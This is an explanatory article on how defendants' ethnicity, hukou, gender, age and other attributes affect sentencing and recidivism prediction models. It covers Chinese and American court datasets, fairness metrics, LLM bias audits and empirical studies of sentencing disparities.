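# Defendants' demographic and socioeconomic attributes in sentencing and recidivism prediction

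## What do these systems predict, and how can a defendant's background affect the result?

Courts and researchers use statistical models to make two predictions about people in the criminal justice system. Sentencing prediction estimates the sentence a court would impose on the facts of a case, usually in months of prison. Recidivism prediction estimates the chance that a person will offend again, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction. Both rely on records that describe the defendant as well as the offence. These records may include the defendant's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, education and address, and in China also the *hukou*, a household registration that records where a person is registered and has traditionally classed people as rural or urban. Some of these details, such as ethnicity and gender, are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment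 based on them.

Governments sometimes pursue sentencing prediction and recidivism prediction in one programme. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Oh, 2026) reports that South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025, and that its declared tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism. The two tasks have different standards for a correct answer, so a defendant's background can distort them in different ways.

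### Predicting what a judge would do

Sentencing prediction belongs to the field of legal judgment prediction. A 2018 Chinese competition, which drew 601 teams, set three subtasks that later work still uses. As Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018) explain in *Overview of CAIL2018*, a model must predict the relevant law articles, the charge and the prison term from a written description of the facts. One example in *CAIL2018* (2018), the paper on the competition's dataset, pairs the facts about a defendant named Hu with Article 234 of the criminal code, the charge of intentional injury and a term of 12 months.

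The prison term is the hardest of the three to predict. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fraud case from Hunan Province, in which a man named Deng obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. The national statute sets a higher penalty band for larger sums but gives no figures, and a notice from the provincial high court puts 50,000 yuan in the band that starts at three years. Deng had confessed, paid compensation and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the judge sentenced him to three years. The sentence depended partly on rules scattered across several documents and partly on discretion. Most systems simplify the task by choosing among intervals, such as six to nine months. Seven conventional text classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested on such cases picked the right interval out of ten between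 36 and 42 percent of the time.

The choice of training cases also limits what a model can predict. Chen and colleagues followed earlier practice and removed cases that ended in death, life imprisonment or no prison term, so their training data contained no acquittals. Oh argues that a Korean system should treat guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as separate stages, because the way engineers define the task has legal consequences.

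Accuracy here means agreement with past judges, since the data contain no independent record of the sentence each person deserved. If judges had given migrants longer terms than locals for the same theft, a model could score well by doing the same. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) shows how closely a model can reproduce a judge's habits. Zambrano trained some models on the child custody rulings of individual French appeal judges and another on the pooled rulings of many. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 92.85 percent, while the pooled model reached 82.63 percent with 20 to 100 times as many examples. Zambrano chose custody disputes because French law gives judges unusual freedom in them, so the gap may be smaller in sentencing.

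### Predicting what a person will do

Recidivism tools predict whether a person will reoffend. Tsvetilova (2025) discusses COMPAS, OxRec, HART and PATTERN in *Report on the relevance of gender and other sensitive characteristics*. American judges consult such tools when deciding bail and sometimes when sentencing, and parole boards use them too. The developer of COMPAS built its recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) note in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

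Nobody observes offending directly, so developers train and test their models on rearrest, reconviction or reincarceration. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) treats this substitution as a serious obstacle to measuring racial bias. Arrest records omit crimes that never reach the police and include some people who did nothing. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates a group's total offences by dividing its arrests by the share of its offences that lead to arrest. Ten arrests imply 50 offences if police make one arrest for every five offences, and 100 if they make one for every ten.

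*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that even for violent crimes, which police take more seriously, arrest rates vary widely between types of crime and between jurisdictions. A tool trained on rearrests would therefore underestimate the risk of reoffending for people who live where police make fewer arrests per crime.

### One defendant, two predictions

Wang, an invented defendant, is 24. He left school at 15, his household registration (hukou) is in a village in another province, and he works on building sites in the city where he stole an electric scooter. He has confessed, and he has one earlier arrest. Article 264 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's English text, allows up to three years in prison or lighter penalties for stealing a "relatively large amount" of property.

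A sentencing model uses the written facts of Wang's case. Its features, the pieces of information it bases its prediction on, might include the value of the scooter and the confession. Its target, the recorded outcome that developers trained it to predict, is the prison term. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the terms in many thousands of earlier judgments. Given Wang's facts, the finished model might show the judge "Article 264, theft, eight months".

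Suppose the court also has a recidivism tool of the American type. Its inputs are Wang's age, his number of earlier arrests, whether he has a steady job, and the district where he lives. The tool is trained in the same way on earlier defendants, but the target is whether each was arrested again within two years. Its output is a probability, say 45 percent, or simply the label "high risk". The confession that shortened Wang's predicted sentence may not affect this result, but his age may affect it a good deal, even though it earns him no reduction under the criminal code.

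### How background enters

A defendant's background affects the result most directly when it is an explicit feature, a field that someone fills in. The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, have an AI Sentencing System that the judiciary developed with a company called Sarawak Information Systems, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists the system's parameters as employment status, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. The system's recommendation does not bind the judge. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that the company told critics it had removed a "race" variable.

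A model can also pick up a defendant's background from the text of a case. If it reads the whole description of Wang's case, it may find "farmer" or "registered in another province", although no developer chose occupation or hukou as a feature. Any word that appeared with longer prison terms in past judgments can increase the predicted term. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility for the level of the court in *LLMs on Trial*. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model might learn to predict a harsher penalty merely because the text names a higher court.

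The remaining way a defendant's background can affect the result is through proxies. A proxy is a feature that carries information about an attribute because the two are correlated, as neighbourhood is with ethnicity. A model with no field for ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently if its inputs include the defendant's address. Many papers also call rearrest a proxy for offending, which is a separate use of the word.

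Neighbourhood also shows how a feature and a flawed target can combine. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, ask what follows when two people have the same arrest record and only one lives in a heavily policed area. Some invented numbers make their argument concrete:

- Each man has two arrests for theft. Police make one arrest per five thefts in the heavily policed district and one per ten in the other, so the records suggest about 10 thefts and 20 thefts.
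- Behaviour changes over time, and people with unusually low or high counts tend to drift towards the average. If the average is 14 thefts and each man moves halfway towards it, the next period brings 12 thefts and 17.
- At the same arrest rates, those thefts lead to 2.4 arrests in the heavily policed district and 1.7 in the other.

The man who steals less is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the district as an input will therefore rank him as the higher risk, which is correct for arrests but wrong for thefts. This assumes that the district itself has little influence on how much people steal. In simulations, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that when neighbourhood had only a weak link to behaviour, leaving it out made predictions of arrest worse but predictions of behaviour better. They had to simulate the behaviour because no record of it exists, so the result depends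 on an assumption that real data cannot easily confirm.

### When background is legally relevant

*LEEC* (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2023) labels 15,831 Chinese judgments for circumstances that the law makes relevant to the sentence, such as confession, voluntary surrender and justifiable defence. It also labels extra-legal factors, which may affect the sentence even though the law does not make them relevant. It draws on criminological theory to justify including two of these, ethnicity and hukou (household registration). Ethnicity is included because of group threat theory, which holds that a majority that feels threatened by a minority may treat the minority's members more harshly through the justice system. Hukou is included because of focal concern theory, which holds that judges with little time and incomplete information weigh blame, danger to the community and practical constraints,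 and may judge rural migrants differently as a result.

The same attribute can be legally relevant in some cases but not others. Under Article 385 of the China Daily text, only "a state functionary" can commit the crime of taking bribes, so a court must establish the defendant's occupation. Article 264 applies to "whoever steals", and Wang's work on building sites is no reason for a longer or shorter term. Similarly, the general part of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) requires a lighter or mitigated punishment for offenders under 18 and has a separate rule for those who have reached 75, but has no such rule for the ages in between.

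Some sentencing differences related to a defendant's occupation or age are lawful, and a study that ignored this would count them as bias. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded bribery, embezzlement and other "duty crimes" of officials when they tested occupation and education, and excluded minors and the oldest defendants when they tested age. Lawful differences are harder to separate from bias in recidivism tools, because developers often choose features that predict well, whether or not a sentencing statute mentions them.

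Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A model would do this if it added two months to the sentence whenever a defendant belonged to an ethnic minority. Disparate impact means that a rule produces worse results for a group without mentioning that group. For example, if a model added two months for having no fixed address in the city, and most people without one came from an ethnic minority, that minority would serve longer terms. Jurisdictions differ in which attributes they protect and whether they forbid disparate impact.

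### Measuring unequal results

Researchers who audit recidivism tools usually compare groups. Suppose a tool labels 100 people from group A and 100 from group B as high or low risk, and police records show who was arrested again within two years.

| Label and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, arrested again | 30 | 15 |
| High risk, not arrested again | 20 | 10 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 10 | 15 |
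| Low risk, not arrested again | 40 | 60 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 40 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were labelled high-risk, which is 20 of 60 in group A (33 percent) and 10 of 70 in group B (14 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were labelled low-risk, which is 10 of 40 in group A (25 percent) and 15 of 30 in group B (50 percent). The tool's errors therefore tend to be too severe for group A and too lenient for group B.

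Predictive parity holds when people labelled high risk are arrested again at the same rate in every group. This tool meets that condition, since 30 of 50 and 15 of 25 are both 60 percent. Calibration requires equal rates across groups for every score a tool can give. This tool's only other label is low risk, and 20 percent of the low-risk people in each group had a new arrest, so it is also calibrated. The tool passes both fairness tests even though its error rates differ widely between the groups. This conflict arises from the unequal base rates, and it became central to the dispute over COMPAS. All four measures also share the weakness of using new arrests to stand for new crimes. If Wang had been labelled high risk and stole another scooter without being caught, he would count as a false positive.

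Sentencing models need to be checked differently, because no later event shows whether a predicted sentence was right. One can compare predictions with the sentences judges gave, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. Hu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which judges sentenced both men and women to 150 months, while a model predicts 100 months for the men and 200 for the women, an error of 50 months for each group.

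A counterfactual test changes one attribute in a case description, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's outputs. Hu and colleagues ran this test on large language models using 1,100 real Chinese judgments. They wrote alternatives for the sentence that states the attribute. For ethnicity, the defendant is either "Han Chinese" or "from an ethnic minority". For household registration (hukou), the defendant is registered either locally or in another province, so the test concerns outsiders rather than rural people as such. They submitted each version as a separate query, instructing the model to act as a judge and return the prison term in months.

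A single changed answer is little evidence of bias, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a regression on the logarithm of the term, comparing versions of the same judgment, and they report bias only when the terms shift consistently in one direction. The test still measures only the effect of the altered sentence in the case description. If Wang's description called him a local but still named his home village, the model could infer his origins from the village's name.

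## How do personal details in court records become model features?

A short paragraph near the start of a Chinese criminal judgment identifies the defendant. It typically gives sex, birth date, ethnicity, occupation, education and registered residence. Most of what researchers know about the backgrounds of Chinese defendants comes from this paragraph.

*LEEC for Judicial Fairness*, the final version of the LEEC paper by Xue, Liu and colleagues, includes an example about a driver named Xie, who hit and killed a person standing in the road. The table lists details from the judgment beside the entries in the printed data row.

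| Detail in the judgment | Entry in the data row |
|---|---|
| Surname Xie | Name: Xie |
| Male | Gender: Male |
| Born 27 September 1992 | Birth: 1992/9/27 |
| Han | Nation: Han |
| Registered in Gaoyang, Hebei | Place: Gaoyang, Hebei province |
| Farmer | No field |
| Junior high school education | No field |
| Three years in prison | Imprisonment: 1; term: 36 months |
| Sentence suspended for four years | No field |
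| Family paid 460,000 yuan to the victim's relatives | Compensation: 0 |

Most of these entries are close to copying, but the last one took some legal knowledge because the compensation field is for payments that the court orders, and Xie's family had paid voluntarily. Because some fields are missing, a model using this row would be trained on Xie's 36-month sentence without any information that the court had suspended it. Xue and colleagues printed only the fields they used to test extraction software, and their full label system is much wider.

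A developer still has to turn the row into features. The birth date becomes an age, "Male" becomes 1, and "Han" might become 0 in a column for ethnic minorities. "Gaoyang, Hebei province" has no obvious number, so the developer must decide what a feature based on the place should measure.

### Building LEEC

Xue and colleagues took their judgments from two of other researchers' public collections, LeCaRD, built to test similar-case search, and LEVEN, built to detect events in legal text. Removing duplicates left 15,919 documents from cases filed between 2001 and 2021. Since the collections were built for other purposes, there is little reason to expect a representative sample of Chinese criminal cases.

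The final version has 155 labels, covering defendants, victims, crimes and the case as a whole. A team led by law professors took the legal circumstances from the criminal code and judicial interpretations. For extra-legal factors, they reviewed 178 quantitative studies published in 22 Chinese law journals between 2018 and 2022, along with international work on sentencing. They also interviewed 11 legal researchers, three legal aid officers and a lawyer. One researcher recalled hearing a judge say that a female offender "must have suffered a lot". The lawyer, who had handled over 2,000 cases, believed gender, ethnicity, age and employment status influenced judges.

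This method favours attributes that earlier researchers had already measured, most of whom also worked from published judgments. The list Xue and colleagues published in 2023 has fields for the defendant's occupation and education but not income.

After interviews and several hours of practice, law students annotated the cases using a 155-page guideline. They linked each detail to a particular person, because a third of the cases have more than one defendant. In cases with more than seven defendants, they annotated only the first seven.

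To check consistency, two people annotated part of each student's work. The resulting kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.71. The usual formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agreed on 90 percent of entries, and chance alone would have produced 65 percent agreement, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Annotators probably agreed more often about a defendant's sex than about whether several people had committed a joint crime, but the published figure covers the whole dataset and doesn't separate agreement by attribute.

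### How accurately software fills in the fields

Annotation by hand is slow. One researcher told Xue and colleagues that a scholar might need two or three months to extract the labels for one analysis, so they tested software on 21 of the simpler fields. Conventional extraction models learn from annotated judgments to find the relevant words and copy them out. The best of these, PTPCG, found 78 percent of the entries it should have found, and 87 percent of the entries it extracted were correct, giving an F1 score of 82 percent. The other four had F1 scores between 53 and 72 percent.

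Xue and colleagues also gave language models the text of each judgment and a list of fields to fill in. They scored these models by a different measure, the share of entries that matched the human annotation. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 71 percent, and ChatGLM3, a Chinese model, scored 49 percent. Some judgments were too long for the models to read in full.

Both models copied Xie's sex, birth date, ethnicity and registered place correctly but made mistakes about the legal outcome. GPT-3.5 counted the family's voluntary payment as part of the court's ruling, and ChatGLM3 recorded no prison sentence. Both also left out two co-defendants, Ge and Fu, who had helped Xie escape. An analyst who relied on such output would have fairly good personal details but unreliable sentencing data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can read much longer documents, so the scores are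 a poor guide to what software can do now.

### Datasets without the identifying paragraph

*CAIL2018*, a competition dataset, omits the paragraph that identifies the defendant. It draws on 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, the public website of the Supreme People's Court. Keeping only single-defendant judgments and removing rare charges left 2,676,075 cases. The model's input is the section of the judgment that describes the facts. Search patterns extract the law articles, the charge and the prison term from the ruling. In the paper's example, the only personal detail with its own field is the defendant's name, which the English version gives as "Miss./Mr. Hu" because nothing in the row indicates the person's sex.

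Without further work, nobody can use CAIL2018's fields to check whether a model treats Han and minority defendants alike. However, even with the paragraph removed, the fact section may still mention a defendant's background.

Judges also control what the fact section contains. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, point out that a judge usually settles the facts only when reaching a judgment. In 657 Chinese civil cases, they compared predictions based on the judge's facts with predictions based on the evidence the parties submitted. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.8 percent with the facts and 50.7 percent with the evidence. Criminal cases may differ, but models for those cases also read an account that a court wrote after hearing the case.

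Some newer work avoids free text and uses legal factors alone. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, built a dataset for one offence, intentional bodily harm, and a formula that follows the order in which Chinese judges calculate a sentence. Leaving out random variation, it is:

term = (a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₃ + ex₄) × ∏(1 + pᵢzᵢ) × (1 + Σqⱼvⱼ + η)

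Here *a* is the legal starting point, and x₁ to x₄ count the victims with slight, minor, serious and fatal injuries, respectively. The *z* terms are circumstances that the sentencing guidelines apply first, and the *v* terms are other legal circumstances. If the result falls outside the range the law allows, the model moves it to the nearest limit. Every other influence on the sentence, including any effect of the defendant's background, goes into the constant η or the random error.

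Suppose courts gave migrants terms 10 percent longer than locals for the same conduct, and 30 percent of defendants were migrants. If the model had no feature for migration, η would settle at roughly 0.03, raising everyone's predicted term by 3 percent. Compared with the actual sentences, predictions would be slightly too long for locals and about 6 percent too short for migrants. The model would not repeat the unequal treatment, but its users could not detect it. This assumes the two groups have similar legal circumstances. If migrants less often had the money to compensate victims, and the model included compensation, the weight on compensation could absorb part of the migrant penalty.

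### What coding choices conceal

When a dataset keeps personal details, its users still have to sort them into categories. Hukou (household registration) is the hardest to categorize. LEEC includes it because of research on rural-to-urban migrants, whose hukou is both rural and from outside the city, but a simple code records only one of these facts. The table shows the choice for Wang, the scooter thief from a village in another province, and three other invented defendants in the same city.

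| Defendant | Rural or urban code | Local or non-local code |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, from a village in another province | Rural | Non-local |
| Villager registered within the city's boundaries | Rural | Local |
| Accountant registered in a city in another province | Urban | Non-local |
| Lifelong city resident | Urban | Local |

If judges are harsher towards outsiders, coding defendants as rural or urban shrinks the measured difference, because it groups Wang with a local villager who isn't treated more harshly. Coding them as local or non-local similarly shrinks the measured effect of any bias against country people, because it groups Wang with the accountant. Hu and colleagues used the local or non-local code, so a bias against country people could go undetected in their results.

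Researchers can also confuse a defendant's birthplace with his registered place. In 2023 Xue and colleagues listed separate fields for birthplace, registered place and current address. But their list for the extraction test links the short field "Place" to birthplace, while Xie's entry is his registered place. The two are the same for many people, but they differ for someone who was born in a village and later moved their registration to a city. A researcher who used birthplace to measure hukou would misclassify that person as a migrant. The same list links "Nation" to nationality, although Xie's entry is "Han", an ethnic group.

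LEEC records each defendant's ethnic group by the name given in the judgment. Hu and colleagues' "ethnic minority" category combines dozens of peoples with different relations to the state. Xue and colleagues included ethnicity because earlier research had found discrimination against "problem minorities", groups that officials see as a threat to public order. Suppose one such group made up a tenth of minority defendants and received sentences 20 percent longer than Han defendants, while every other minority received the same sentences as the Han. The merged category would show a gap of only 2 percent, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise. Separate categories would reveal the larger gap if the dataset had enough defendants from that group.

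Education and occupation lose detail in the same way. LEEC has ten levels of education, from illiteracy to a doctorate, which Hu and colleagues reduced to two, "below high school" and "high school or above". Xie, who finished junior high school, falls into the same group as someone who cannot read. They grouped occupations as farmer, worker and unemployed, which leaves no category for a shopkeeper or a teacher.

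Many judgments omit some of these details. Xue and colleagues generally treated an unmentioned detail as missing. They made an exception for yes-or-no facts that courts almost always mention when true, such as a counterclaim by the defendant, and entered 0 when the judgment didn't mention them. Applying that exception to personal details would be risky, because a defendant with no stated ethnicity would count as Han and one with no stated registered place would count as local.

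Deleting incomplete rows can also distort a comparison between groups. If courts always recorded where outsiders were registered but left this out for locals in minor cases, deletion would mostly remove locals with short sentences. Locals would then appear to receive harsher sentences, on average, than they do.

### Judgments that never appear online

All of these datasets come from judgments that courts chose to publish. In 2014, the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts to upload their decisions, according to Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. American researchers collected roughly 44 million judgments that courts uploaded between 2013 and mid-2018, and 96 million more from then until 2022.

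Annual publication peaked in 2020 and then fell by almost three-quarters in three years. Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023) translates the December 2023 statement in which the court gave the figures for this decline. Uploads rose again in 2024, according to Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024). *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026) gives the latest annual figure.

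| Period | Judgments published online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023, to 22 December | 5.11 million |
| 2024, January to November | Over 8.1 million |
| 2025 | Almost 11 million |

These totals cover every kind of case. Only 4 percent of the courts' caseload in 2025 was criminal, so the recovery may have been weaker for criminal cases. Wu and Yang also say it is unclear whether the increase since 2024 extends to all regions and case types.

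The court cited usability, privacy and security to justify the decline. It said that some people who had taken employers to court were later turned down for jobs because the judgments were online. Publishing the personal details that researchers use to look for discrimination can therefore expose people to discrimination.

Wu and Yang estimate how many cases are missing by using case numbers, which each division of a court assigns in order. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same reasoning to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. In its standard form, the estimate is m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest number seen and k is the count of numbers seen. If a criminal division has published 60 judgments and the highest case number is 99, it probably handled about 100 cases and published 60 percent of them. When the estimates were compared with 110 known totals, the median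 error was 4.1 percent for criminal cases.

By this method, courts published about 68 percent of their criminal cases from 2013 to 2018. The share was often significantly lower in Xinjiang and Tibet, where many people are Uyghur or Tibetan. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the website between 2020 and 2021. Wu and Yang describe these deletions as somewhat ad hoc, with no consistent political pattern.

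Unpublished judgments bias a comparison between groups when the decision to publish depends on the sentence or on something related to it. If a court withheld a random half of its judgments, the average sentence for each group would stay about the same, and estimates would only be less precise. But suppose a court sentences 100 minority defendants, 80 of them to 12 months and the other 20, whose cases are politically sensitive, to 60 months. Their average sentence is 21.6 months, against 18 months for Han defendants. If the court withholds the 20 sensitive judgments, the published average for minority defendants falls to 12 months, and they wrongly appear to have received shorter sentences than Han defendants.

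Nobody outside the courts can tell how far this happens, because they would need to see the missing judgments. In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court announced a national database of judgments that only court staff can use. A model trained on it could learn from cases that independent researchers cannot see, which would make an outside audit harder.

Even published judgments have lost information. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) describes courts that replaced judges' names with "XXX" and removed case numbers, until the Supreme People's Court told them to stop in January 2026. Without judges' names, a researcher cannot compare how one judge treats different defendants. Wu and Yang's estimate depends on the case numbers.

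### American court records

American courts often record personal details in separate fields, so researchers there have less text to interpret. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,476,967 Wisconsin criminal cases from 2000 to 2018. The court records listed each defendant's race and sex, and the researchers calculated age from the date of birth.

A ready-made field may be inaccurate. The court system warns that its race field contains "subjective information", generally from the agency that filed the case. About 5 percent of defendants were recorded as white in one case and as another race in a different one. When measuring fairness, Ash and colleagues counted these people under the other race. They removed another 0.6 percent or so whose entries conflicted in ways they could not resolve.

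Because the records do not give a defendant's income or education, Ash and colleagues used zip codes to attach nine neighbourhood measures based on the 2010 census, including median household income, the share of residents who attended college and the share who are African American. Every defendant from the same zip code has the same values, whether the case dates from 2001 or 2018. A poor defendant in a rich area has a high income value, and the neighbourhood measures can act as proxies for race.

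A model's error rates can differ by race even when it uses no data on race or neighbourhood. Ash and colleagues trained a model only on sex, age, type of offence and criminal history. Among people with no recorded reoffending within two years, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 33 percent of Native Americans and 20 percent of Hispanic defendants. Recorded reoffending was also more common among Native Americans (56 percent) than among Hispanic defendants (39 percent), which may explain part of the gap.

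Wisconsin's data also have gaps that depend on the sentences courts imposed. Someone in jail has little opportunity to reoffend in the community, so Ash and colleagues treated the reoffending outcome as missing when the sentence was longer than 180 days. As a result, it is missing for 12.9 percent of cases with African American defendants and 6.7 percent of those with white defendants.

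## Do courts already sentence people differently by background?

A model trained on past judgments can repeat unequal treatment only if those judgments contain some. Researchers usually look for it with a regression, which estimates how a sentence changes with one circumstance while the others stay fixed. For thefts like Wang's, a simple version is:

term = a + b × migrant + c × value stolen + d × confession + random error

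"Migrant" is 1 for a defendant registered elsewhere and 0 for a local. The model controls for the value stolen and whether the defendant confessed, so if b is 2, migrants receive on average two months more than locals with the same recorded theft value and confession status. Researchers can control only for what the records contain, so b also includes the effect of any unrecorded circumstance that differs between the two groups.

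### Migrants in Chinese courts

*Hukou Status and Sentencing in the Wake of Internal Migration* (Kuang and Jiang, 2018) compared rural-to-urban migrants with urban defendants. Courts were more likely to send the migrants to prison, and the gap was wider in places with more migrants. The comparison cannot separate any bias against rural people from any bias against outsiders.

*Constraint and Inclusion* (Wang and Hu, April 2026), a larger study, analysed more than 160,000 judgments that China's lowest courts issued in 2020 and 2021. It counted defendants as migrants if their hukou (household registration) was outside the place where the crime occurred. After controlling for the case and the jurisdiction, it found that migrants received longer terms than locals for comparable offences. This definition of a migrant also includes a burglar who travels to a neighbouring city for one night. If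 travelling offenders are more professional, that may explain part of the gap.

The gap varied with city size and migrants' region of origin. Courts treated migrants more leniently in small and medium-sized cities, and in many large ones, where employers needed migrant labour. They were harsher in the largest cities. Migrants from regions with speech similar to the local speech received heavier penalties than those from regions where it differed more. Wang and Hu suggest that judges see culturally close migrants as more of a threat.

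By contrast, Liu, Zhao and Messner found that among about 1,800 inmates of four prisons in southern China, migrants had received less severe punishment than prisoners with a local urban hukou. The migrants' younger age accounted for the difference. But a sample of prisoners omits everyone the courts spared prison, and Kuang and Jiang found a penalty for migrants in the decision to imprison.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose courts convict 100 locals and 100 migrants. In each group, 50 people committed a minor offence, which carries 6 months if the court imposes prison, and 50 committed a serious one, which carries 36 months. The courts imprison everyone who committed the serious offence, but only 10 of the locals and 40 of the migrants who committed the minor one. The average term is then 31 months for imprisoned locals and about 23 for imprisoned migrants, so a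 survey of prisoners would suggest leniency towards migrants.

### Ethnic minorities in Chinese courts

Drug cases are useful for comparing ethnic groups because the weight of the drugs provides a numerical measure of how serious the crime was. *Ethnic Discrimination in Criminal Sentencing in China* (Hou and Truex, 2022) found that minority defendants in Yunnan received sentences about 2.1 to 7.5 months longer than Han defendants for similar drug crimes. Across all provinces, the gap was largest for ethnic groups heavily involved in the drug trade. Hou and Truex attribute this to the groups' reputation as "problem minorities" who cause instability. The gap might also arise because members of those groups hold more senior roles in trafficking networks, which the weight of the drugs would not measure.

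Whether minorities in China receive harsher sentences depends on the province. *Ethnic Bias in the Chinese Local Courts?*, from the Center for Study of Contemporary China, describes results Hou presented from over 120,000 drug cases in four southern provinces. For the same quantity of drugs, minorities received harsher sentences in Yunnan and Guangxi, about equal sentences in Guangdong and lighter ones in Sichuan. Chinese policy calls for some leniency towards minorities, and courts in Sichuan may apply it more fully.

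The effect of a defendant's background also depends on the crime. Peng and Cheng (2022), in *Ethnic Disparity in Chinese Theft Sentencing*, ran linear regressions on 22,902 observations from theft cases in China's five autonomous regions and found that defendants from large minority groups received lighter sentences. They argue that judges favour these groups to win their obedience, but only for crimes unrelated to separatism. Hou and Truex also start from the state's concern with order, but use it to explain harsher sentences. A theory of social control is therefore hard to test unless it specifies in advance which crimes will bring leniency.

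In an unpublished paper, *Ethnic Disparity in Criminal Sentences in China*, Peng and Tanaka (2024) studied verdicts from across the country. They report that minority defendants received sentences 6.7 percent longer than those of Han defendants and were 34.9 percent more likely to receive the death penalty. The disparity was larger for crimes associated with social unrest, which fits the limit Peng and Cheng place on their own theory.

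Most of the disparity that Peng and Tanaka found came from differences in severity between courts. Suppose one court gives everyone 12 months for a certain theft and another gives everyone 18. If a fifth of Han defendants and four-fifths of minority defendants appear in the harsher court, their average terms are 13.2 and 16.8 months, even though neither court treats the groups differently. Controlling for the court removes this gap. That is right for studying how individual judges treat defendants, but minority defendants still serve longer terms.

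### Gender, age, education and work

Xue and colleagues used LEEC, their dataset of annotated judgments, to run an ordinary linear regression of the length of fixed-term imprisonment on several defendant attributes at once. Women, older defendants and less educated defendants tended to receive shorter terms, while unemployed defendants tended to receive longer ones. The researchers set out to study ethnicity too, but they don't mention an ethnic gap when they discuss the results. They call the analysis exploratory and preliminary.

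The researchers proposed their explanations after seeing the results. They suggest that courts may regard poorly educated defendants as disadvantaged and less blameworthy, and unemployed defendants as a risk to social stability. But both groups are disadvantaged, and the same two ideas could have explained the opposite pattern equally well.

An experiment gives firmer evidence about gender. In *Sex Disparities in Sentencing and Judges' Beliefs*, Yan and Lao (2022) asked judges at China's National Judges College to recommend sentences for written cases in which the defendant's sex varied. The judges recommended lighter sentences for women in the homicide case but harsher ones in the fraud and drug trafficking cases. Hidden differences in the seriousness of the crimes cannot explain this, because the researchers wrote the cases. However, the judges knew that nobody would serve the sentences.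 LEEC's single average for women could likewise hide lighter sentences for some offences and harsher ones for others.

### Poverty and ethnicity in England and Norway

European data cover income and neighbourhood in more detail. In *Testing the interrelationship between area deprivation and ethnic disparities in sentencing*, Pina-Sánchez, Morales and colleagues (2025) analysed 47,851 cases from 2018 to 2020 in the Crown Court, which handles the more serious crimes in England and Wales. They controlled for the specific offence, age, sex, guilty plea and convictions since 2011, and allowed for differences between courts. The table shows the adjusted percentage of offenders given a custodial sentence. The last two columns compare the least and most deprived tenths of neighbourhoods.

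| Offence group | White | Ethnic minority | Least deprived | Most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 58 | 65 | 55 | 58 |
| Assault | 58 | 61 | 48 | 58 |
| Burglary | 73 | 75 | 69 | 71 |
| Breach of a court order | 62 | 62 | 51 | 63 |
| Fraud | 51 | 53 | 48 | 49 |
| Sexual offences | 53 | 56 | 48 | 52 |
| Theft | 54 | 53 | 49 | 50 |
| Robbery | 75 | 77 | 72 | 73 |

The ethnic gap was statistically significant only for drug offences and assault. The gap for drug offences did not shrink when Pina-Sánchez and colleagues added neighbourhood deprivation to the model, which is evidence against some British politicians' argument that class explained ethnic gaps in sentencing. Deprivation had a large effect of its own for assault and breach offences. Since April 2024, sentencing guidelines have listed a deprived background as a possible reason for a lighter sentence, so these gaps may have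 changed.

Ethnicity and deprivation also appeared to interact, but only for breach. In the most deprived areas, 73 percent of minority offenders and 61 percent of white offenders received custody, compared with 48 and 58 percent in areas of average deprivation. This was the only positive result in eight tests and came from just 1,035 cases, so it could easily be chance.

In Norway, the public broadcaster NRK worked with the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports on a similar analysis. *Norway's criminal justice system is regularly hailed as a model* describes how the journalists collected 9,019 district court verdicts from 2022 and 2023, about half of those issued, and matched defendants' names to the national tax list to find their incomes. They dropped cases with rare offences or circumstances, which left 5,224. Their controls included the sections of the criminal code and the aggravating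 and mitigating circumstances, which GPT-4 helped to identify in the verdicts.

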